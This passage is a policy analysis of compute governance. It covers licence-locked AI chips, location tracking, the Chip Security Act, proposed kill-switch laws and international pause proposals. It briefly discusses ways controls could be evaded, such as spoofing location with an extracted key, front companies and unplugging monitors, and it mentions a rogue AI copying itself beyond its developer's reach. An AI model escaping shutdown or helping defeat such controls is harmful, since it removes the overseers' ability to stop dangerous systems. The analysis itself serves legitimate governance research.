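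Nvidia denied that its chips had a kill switch, but unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) said that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government or national security work. By August 2026, Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centres was close to zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Export rules and China's support for its own chipmakers may explain much of that fall. Still, a company selling chips with a licence lock could not make the denial that Nvidia made.

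### How buyers respond to foreign control

Buyers sometimes accept equipment that a foreign supplier can disable, particularly if nobody else makes it. In 2024, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that ASML could remotely disable its most advanced lithography machines in Taiwan if China invaded. ASML had reassured the Dutch government that it could do this, according to South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*. ASML and TSMC declined to comment. ASML can force a shutdown through the regular servicing and updates the machines need, according to Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*.

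TSMC was the biggest customer for these machines, which only ASML makes and which cost more than €200 million each. It also had reasons to tolerate the shut-off, since Taiwan would probably not want an invader to capture working machines. A customer who feared the authoriser more than an invader would have less reason to accept an AI off-switch.

Europe has reacted more strongly to Chinese solar inverters, the internet-connected devices that turn a solar panel's output into usable electricity. An industry representative quoted in DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026) said that all inverter companies have something like a kill switch, and that control of about 10 gigawatts could seriously disrupt Europe's grid. Chinese makers have supplied equipment for more than 220 gigawatts. No one is known to have used Chinese inverters to shut down part of a European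 grid, but in May 2026 the European Commission confirmed that it was barring the use of EU funds to pay for them.

Even then, the EU let existing inverters stay in use and let member states buy more with their own money. A Commission official expected European inverters to cost only about 2% more. Europe has no similarly cheap substitute for American AI chips. Kellerman cites an estimate that the EU will make 11.7% of the world's chips by 2030, far short of its 20% target, despite a plan to commit €43 billion. European buyers would probably keep buying locked chips for some years while funding alternatives.

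Owners of inverters can also protect themselves with firewalls, but owners of locked chips cannot, because blocking the licences would shut down the chips. TechCentral reported that utility companies usually install firewalls to stop inverters from communicating directly with China, although US experts have found undocumented communication devices in some inverters.

### What defenders offer

Defenders first propose openness. Petrie and colleagues want published designs and software that chip owners can compile themselves, with no secret access for anyone. Combined with scans of sampled chips, this would address the fear of hidden functions fairly well, though outsiders would still have to investigate the factory and the process that puts keys into chips. Openness would not restrain an authoriser whose right to refuse authorisation was public.

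Petrie and colleagues also argue that governments don't need special chips to control computing. A government could let only licensed cloud companies buy AI chips and order them to monitor their customers. This is a good reply to fears about a government's power over its own citizens, but a weaker reply to the fears of foreign buyers. The United States can already order an American cloud company to cut off a customer. It cannot today stop chips that a French company owns and runs in Paris, but a licence lock with American keys would let it do so.

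The law could limit the grounds for refusing a licence. Petrie and colleagues suggest clear limits, perhaps in a constitution, on the rules a government may impose through the chips. The permitted grounds might be theft, proven smuggling or a court's finding of a serious breach, with published reasons and a right of appeal. A foreign customer would have to rely on the courts of the country that held the keys. Stopping an out-of-control AI system would also require a power to refuse licences first and give reasons later, and a government intent on abusing that power would claim an emergency.

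FlexHEG's permanent basic rules for small clusters offer firmer protection against abuse than Petrie's security blocks, which have no such fallback. Under FlexHEG, if a newspaper ran a few dozen chips, an official could not cut it off by refusing to authorise them.

Shared control is the main answer to coercion, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes that several countries must agree before anyone revokes a licence. But a dead man's switch stops a chip unless its licence is renewed, so making renewal harder to refuse also makes it easier to obtain. If five parties held keys and a chip stopped only when all five refused, any one of them could keep it running, including a government that was helping smugglers. Separate regional keys have the same problem. If Europe held the only keys to the chips in Europe, foreign governments could not switch them off, whether to coerce Europe or to stop it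 from breaking an agreement.

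## Off-switches in law and in proposals for international agreements

No government is publicly known to require a licence lock in AI chips. The US measures closest to becoming law would help officials find smuggled chips, and another bill would let officials order companies to shut down their own models. Some researchers' proposals for international limits go further and include an off-switch alongside inspections and registers of chips.

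### From a start-up lock to a location check

In May 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, described a plan to enforce US export controls through the chips themselves. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, each advanced chip would contact a secure server, and the delay in the signal would show roughly which country the chip was in. Foster also wanted to stop chips from starting without the proper export licence.

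A chip cannot check a legal document, so this lock would have needed something like a signed operating licence. Tom's Hardware considered the lock much harder to build than the location check. Foster left the method to be worked out in later talks with chipmakers.

The Chip Security Act, which Foster sponsors with the Republican Bill Huizenga, adopted only the location check. It was introduced in the House on 15 May 2025 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). According to the original text (Rep. Huizenga's office, *Chip Security Act*, 2025), the United States could relax some export controls and send larger shipments to more partner countries if the new mechanisms made smuggling easier to detect.

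### What the Chip Security Act would require

Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, set out detailed terms on 28 June 2026 as a proposed addition to the annual defence bill. The final wording may differ. If those terms became law on 31 December 2026, the Commerce Department would have to meet these deadlines:

1. By late July 2027, it reports to Congress on which security mechanisms it plans to require.
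2. By late September 2027, it publishes draft rules.
3. By the end of 2027, it issues final rules, and every AI chip covered by them needs a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted it to a forbidden country.
4. By the end of 2028, it completes the first of several yearly studies of stronger mechanisms.
5. By the end of 2030, it may require stronger mechanisms that the first study identified.

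"Mechanism" here has a broad meaning that includes regular inspections of the buyer's site, statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, and timed signals to a server at a known place. The department could also approve other methods and set different requirements for different regions and companies. A chip might therefore comply without any change to its hardware or software.

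The rules would apply to data-centre AI chips when someone exports or transfers them abroad. They would not cover chips in the United States, or chips already abroad until someone transfers them.

If the mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be, the rules may require the company to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. Investigators can follow up and the government can impose penalties, but the chip keeps running.

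The department could also waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, conflicted with national security, and left foreign chips on the market that other export-control powers could not address. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

### The clause on kill switches

Under Huizenga's amendment, nothing in the section directs the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing disables a chip outside a permitted area). This wording is weaker than CAIS Action Fund's description of the bill as explicitly forbidding kill switches.

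The kill-switch clause states what the law does not require, but it is not a ban, and another clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers under export control law. The amendment therefore leaves open whether the department could use those powers to require a lock, although a chipmaker would surely cite the kill-switch clause in court.

The amendment would also be useful to people who want locks, because the yearly studies would have to consider methods of preventing unauthorised use, which could include operating licences. For each method, the department would estimate the cost of tampering with chips or getting around the protection at scale. Nobody has published such an estimate for an off-switch. A desk study would not produce a reliable one, but the department could pay people to attack real chips.

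### How the terms became looser

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the May 2025 version of the act with the one a House committee passed in March 2026. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the differences are plain from the text. The later version extends the deadline for the first mechanisms from 180 days after enactment to one year, and the deadline for the study of stronger mechanisms from one year to two. It also no longer obliges the department to require what the study recommends.

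The terms loosened again between March and June. The March text called for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June amendment calls for it only as far as the department's own recommendations support it. Under the March text, the department also had to make companies report chips whose location they could not confirm. The June amendment allows the department to do this but does not require it. The department's first report to Congress would therefore determine much of what the law required in practice.

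Rehman also objects that the inspections need only be "periodic". An owner who knows when inspectors are coming has time to move evidence. One who had sold chips to a smuggler could borrow others to fill the gaps in the racks, though inspectors who checked serial numbers might notice. Nuclear inspectors address this problem by visiting at random or at short notice, and the department could do the same without a change in the law.

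### Whether chips can be tracked

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill because it considered the requirements new, untested and possibly unworkable. But Foster later told MIT Technology Review, according to the news site Infobae, that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical talks that the company could comply, though they had never put this in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account.

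The physics supports Foster's position. Kuala Lumpur is about 1,900 kilometres from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a chip's reply within 12 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,800 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. A chip in the same city would normally reply much faster. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a worldwide system would need only a few dozen servers, which would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. None of this shows that the method would withstand an owner who extracted a chip's secret key and let another machine answer for it, so it is fairer to call the method untested than unworkable.

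The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that timed signals were also the cheapest of the bill's options, according to Infobae. Infobae also describes them as the hardest to evade. But the bill treats them as one choice among several, so an exporter might be able to rely on inspections and written statements instead.

Nvidia has built its own tool for locating chips. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes an early version, which the company demonstrated privately in 2025. It estimated a chip's position from communication delays with Nvidia's servers and relied on the confidential computing features of recent chips. Installation was optional, so Nvidia would have learned little about the customers most likely to smuggle.

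On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the tool, called Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool verifies the identity and location of chips for audits by the Commerce Department. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery.

The tool already covered more than 100,000 of Nvidia's data-centre chips, a small share of the total, since the industry had sold the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s by January 2026. But Nvidia, the largest chipmaker, requires some of its customers to accept tracking, which is good evidence that tracking is workable.

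### How many chips are smuggled

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely. According to TRT World, US prosecutors have charged China-linked groups with trying to smuggle Nvidia processors worth more than $160 million. At $30,000 each, that would buy about 5,300 H100s, roughly half the number Petrie's covert project needs. Analysts cited by CSIS estimate that more than a million downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets, nearly 200 times as many.

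In October 2026 Nvidia said the diversion that authorities and journalists had found was insignificant compared with the computing power China already had. That may be true of the cases they found, but prosecutions cover only the smugglers who get caught. The analysts' estimates may include trade that was legal at the time or chips that more than one dealer counted. A good location check would replace these guesses with a count of the chips that fail to respond.

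The case for an off-switch also depends on how many chips go missing each year. If it is a few thousand, better policing may be enough, and a lock on every chip would be a large risk for a small gain. If it is hundreds of thousands, locating them won't help much, because American investigators can't retrieve them from a data centre in China.

Location checks also miss a seemingly legal way to get the same computing power. A Chinese company can rent chips over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia while the chips stay at the location listed in their paperwork. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule against this in November 2026. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that the rule also requires export licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. An off-switch would miss such rentals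 too unless the authoriser checked who was using the chips as well as who owned them, because it would otherwise keep renewing their authorisation.

### The bill's progress through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. According to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, senators added it and two other chip measures to a package of changes to their version of the annual defence bill in July, despite significant opposition from technology companies. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The other, the MATCH Act, aims to make American allies stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

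Support grew in November after reports about Nvidia's links with Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation in the United States for suspected smuggling. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had discussed all three measures with lawmakers but not endorsed them.

On 4 December 2026 Business Standard published a report by Eastland that the congressional leaders whose consent was needed had now all agreed to include the three measures in the final defence bill. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that negotiators had made few changes. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it.

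The measures had a good chance of becoming law. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Nvidia had led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that removed another restriction on chip sales from the previous year's bill, but this time the measures had survived the stage at which such changes are usually made.

### Foster's plan for operating licences

If it passes, the Chip Security Act will help officials learn where chips are, but it won't let them turn off a chip that has ended up where it shouldn't be. According to Infobae, Foster intends to fill that gap with a stricter bill in 2027, which would require licences to operate advanced processors and make each processor verify its licence before connecting.

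This is the closest any announced US bill has come to the off-switch that Petrie and RAND describe, but its effect depends heavily on details that Foster has not made public. A chip that checks its licence only when it starts or connects can run until its next restart, which a smuggler with a reliable power supply could put off for months. To work as a dead man's switch, the licence must also expire while the chip is running. The bill would also have to specify who authorises chips, on what grounds they can refuse, and whether the rule applies to chips inside the United States.

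Foster's party will control the House from January 2027, which should help him get a hearing. He would still need the support of the Senate and the president, and by November 2026 the White House had not endorsed even the location check. Nvidia publicly resisted compulsory tracking until it adopted a form of it, and has argued much more strongly against kill switches.

Petrie estimates that even the weaker firmware lock would take about a year, so a law passed in 2027 would not produce locked chips immediately.

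### Orders to developers

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a July 2026 House bill, would require developers to be able to shut down their systems on an emergency order. It would place no requirements on chips or the companies that make them.

The maximum fine of $20 million a day is large enough to matter to most firms. An H100 that costs $30,000 and lasts five years loses about $16 of its purchase price each day, so the fine equals the daily depreciation of about 1.2 million H100s. Based on chip prices alone, a developer with fewer chips than that would lose more by defying the order than by leaving them all idle. A company might still choose to pay the fine if it expected to earn far more from its model than its chips cost.

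Reason argued in its headline that the act won't stop rogue AI. That is right about a system that has copied itself to computers its developer doesn't control, since the developer can't shut those down, however large the fine. The criticism is less convincing for a system still running on the developer's own servers, where the duty to have a working shutdown procedure could save hours because engineers wouldn't have to invent one during an emergency.

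Officials have already had a leading model taken down without such an act. In June 2026, a month before the bill, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went offline after a letter from the US government. Nobody had to alter or disable a chip, so the hardware remained available for other work, whereas an expired chip licence would have stopped that work too.

The government could rely on a letter because it was dealing with an American company that controlled access to its own model and was willing to comply. A hardware lock could help against a thief or foreign developer who would ignore a letter, if they were using locked chips.

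The measures differ in whom they bind and in what happens to the hardware:

| Measure | Who has to act | What happens to the chips | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Exporters and foreign owners | They keep running while officials look for those that are missing | Cleared for the defence bill, but not yet law |
| Nvidia's location requirement | Some foreign cloud companies | They keep running | Announced company policy |
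| Foster's operating-licence bill | Chipmakers and an authoriser | Those without a valid licence cannot connect | Promised for 2027 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers of powerful AI systems | They remain available after the developer shuts down the model | House bill, introduced in July 2026 |

### The "pause button" proposal

National laws can't stop a race between countries, because each government may fear that a rival will carry on if it stops. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and seven co-authors, one of them from the campaign group PauseAI, proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would work in every participating country. The button is a metaphor, and the pause would happen mainly because an authority stopped approving large training runs.

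The proposal combines about a dozen measures. In the part that relies on operating licences, the steps would be roughly these:

1. An international body sets a limit on the computing used to train one model. The paper mentions 10^25 operations as a possible starting point.
2. A worldwide register records each advanced chip from the factory onwards, and who has it.
3. Each chip receives a licence for a limited number of operations.
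4. When the licence runs low, the owner applies for another, and the authority considers the owner's legal status, its compliance with safety rules and the current level of risk.
5. To begin a pause, the authority refuses licences that would allow training above the limit.
6. Auditors and inspectors look for chips that are missing or still running without permission.

A group of experts would lower the limit as better algorithms made it possible to train dangerous models with less computing power. The paper suggests using tests of a model's general abilities to decide when to lower it. For example, if a new model matched an older one's results with half the computing power, the experts would have a reason to lower the limit.

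The paper does not work out how large each chip's quota should be. To make sure that an owner can't exceed the limit, the quota has to satisfy:

*quota per chip = training limit ÷ number of chips that can work together*

If an owner has 100,000 H100s and a limit of 10^25 operations, each chip's quota is 10^20 operations, which it would use up in about 28 hours at full speed. A hospital with 50 chips could have a quota of 2 × 10^23 operations per chip, enough for more than six years at full speed. The same rule would therefore stop a large developer quickly without interrupting the hospital's work, and nobody would have to examine what either was computing.

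The weak point is that an owner could hide how many chips it has. If the large owner divided its 100,000 chips among ten front companies, each company would appear to have 10,000. Each chip would then get ten times the quota, and together they could perform 10^26 operations. An accurate register of owners is therefore as important as the lock. The quota must also last for the whole pause, because a developer that received a new one every month could save its model and resume training each time.

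*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* compares licences with other ways to restrict chips. Limiting how fast chips can exchange data might take less than a year but, according to the paper, probably wouldn't work for long. The paper cites work in which Google DeepMind trained models across separate sites with about a hundredth of the usual data traffic between them. A licence that counts operations doesn't have this weakness, since chips use up their allowance wherever they are. The paper rates firmware licences as easy to introduce but poor at resisting tampering, and proposes using them while stronger hardware such as FlexHEG is being developed.

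### Where the lock fits among other measures

In an agreement between states, the authority would use the findings of the other measures to decide which licences to refuse. Registers and inspections would show which declared chips were missing, and power meters and satellite images would help find undeclared sites.

Gathering chips in a few large data centres makes inspection and shutdown easier. If a country had its 100,000 most capable chips at five sites instead of 500, inspectors could stay at every site permanently, and the authorities could cut the power instead of waiting for licences to expire. But concentration helps only while the host government cooperates. If the government expels the inspectors, it needs to guard only a few sites to keep control of all the chips.

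Hardware locks would be most useful if a government expelled inspectors. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors in December 2002 and could still use its reactor fuel to make plutonium afterwards. Chips with one-week licences would stop working within a week of a similar expulsion, unless the government's engineers defeated the locks first.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), list hardware controls among the requirements for a halt. But they see no technical obstacle to tracking shipments and inspecting data centres, so a halt could begin with those measures and add locks to new chips later.

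*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), another set of proposals for such a halt, uses the term "Off Switch" more broadly, for the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping dangerous AI work around the world. It leaves many of the arrangements as research questions, including which existing institution could run an agreement and how governments should respond to a suspected violation. It suggests a second round of more expensive and more reliable checks if routine monitoring raises an alarm. Inspectors might, for example, visit the site or go through its logs.

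Licences could give such a process more steps between doing nothing and stopping everything. After a first alarm, the authority might issue one-day licences instead of monthly ones while inspectors investigated. If the owner turned the inspectors away, the authority could refuse licences for the disputed site. It could refuse them for the whole country only if the government was behind the violation. The licences would have to be short before the dispute began, or the first step would take up to a month to have any effect.

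### Separate hardware for verification

Rivals may not trust an off-switch designed by the other side's companies. China would have to rely on Nvidia's circuits, and the United States on whatever Huawei put into its Ascend chips. In a RAND study, Baker and colleagues therefore propose six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, such as whistleblowers.

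A separate device has practical advantages for an agreement. Both sides could help design it, and either could take samples apart. It can be much simpler than an AI chip, so an older factory that both sides trust might be able to make it. It can also go into existing data centres. If someone finds a flaw, the parties can replace the devices and keep the much more expensive chips.

A monitoring device can also become a partial off-switch. Like the network card in some FlexHEG designs, it could stop passing data between servers, and it would do so when a licence expired. That would prevent large training runs, but the 72 chips in one Nvidia NVL72 system could still run a stolen model.

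The obvious way to defeat a separate device is to unplug it or move the chips to another building. Seals, cameras and inspectors can reveal this, but they don't stop the chips from running. A lock built into the chip moves with it, so it protects better against theft and seizure, but separate devices are quicker to introduce and easier for rivals to trust. An agreement could use separate devices first and require built-in locks in later generations of chips.

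### Why a state might accept a lock

Few governments would let a foreign power control their computers without getting something in return. Countries that don't make AI chips could be offered access to them. Ansari describes Belfield's proposal for a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons accept inspections and in exchange keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology. Similarly, a country that the United States doesn't trust with ordinary AI chips might be allowed to buy locked ones. The Chip Security Act contains a small version of this bargain. It would require the Commerce Department to recommend whether countries could receive more chips if those chips had security mechanisms.

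China and the United States can both obtain chips without such an offer, so they would need a different reason to accept locks. Each might accept them on its own chips if the other did the same. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models have been seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023. If the leading American developers stopped, a covert Chinese project might catch up in less than a year. The United States would want proof that this wasn't happening, and China would want proof that the Americans had stopped. With one-week licences, a lock could take effect well within seven months, so the time needed to discover a hidden project would matter much more than the time needed to shut it down.

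A treaty has to apply to both the United States and China. As drafted, the Chip Security Act exempts every chip in the United States, and Foster has not said whether his licences would cover those chips. A treaty that locked only the chips America exports would leave the world's largest AI data centres uncovered, and China would have no reason to sign it.

An off-switch can also be the least intrusive option. The alternatives might be keeping a country's best chips at a guarded site abroad or letting foreign inspectors examine what its companies are computing. With a simple off-switch, the chips can stay in the country, and the authoriser needs to know who has them but not what they are used for. This advantage matters less to a government that fears losing the use of its chips in a dispute, and shared keys only partly remove that fear.

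States also usually want a way to leave a treaty. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a member can withdraw with three months' notice. If locked chips kept receiving licences during a similar notice period, a state with 100,000 H100s could perform about 7.8 × 10^26 operations before it left, enough for 78 training runs at the limit of 10^25 operations. If the licences ended on the day it gave notice, the state would lose the use of its chips for exercising its right to withdraw. A compromise would be to keep licensing small groups of chips and stop the large clusters at once, but a government might think this still restricted its right to leave too much.

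### How ready the measures are

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates twenty hardware measures on a four-step scale. A "currently deployable" measure exists as a working system or functional prototype. A "near-term" measure needs engineering but no basic research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one has no clear route to being built. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

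| Measure | Ansari's rating | What it would do in an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | Currently deployable | Confirm that declared chips are present |
| Measuring a site's power use | Currently deployable for rough detection | Help to find large undeclared sites |
| Register of chips | Near-term | Record who should have which chips |
| Location checks by software | Near-term | Show that a chip has moved |
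| Off-switches and other licences enforced by hardware | Requires R&D | Stop chips that inspectors can't reach |
| Joint cryptographic approval of training runs | Speculative | Let a group of states block a run before it starts |

Most of the measures that can already be used monitor chips or restrict their sale. Those that would enforce a treaty against an unwilling state are the least developed. Joint approval, which several proposals rely on to keep any one government from controlling the switch, has the lowest rating. Nobody has settled how the states would manage the keys, who would be entitled to sign, or what should happen if a state did not respond. Ansari also considers remote disablement politically speculative, even if engineers solve the technical problems, because many states would refuse to depend on whoever controlled it.

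The rating for off-switches is more pessimistic than Petrie's estimate that a firmware lock could be ready within a year, but the two are compatible. A lock that builds on the security features of existing chips needs mostly engineering, and Ansari rates remote licence checks of that kind as near-term. The lower rating applies to a lock that has to withstand a government with physical access to the chips, as a treaty would require.

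Hardware rules are practical while a few companies in a few countries make nearly all advanced chips, but that may change before anyone builds the off-switch. Ansari expects this concentration to weaken in about the time engineers would need to develop the missing measures and install them widely. Export controls under the MATCH Act could prolong the concentration by making it harder for China to build its own factories. But every restriction also gives China more reason to build them and less reason to agree to locks on the chips those factories produce.
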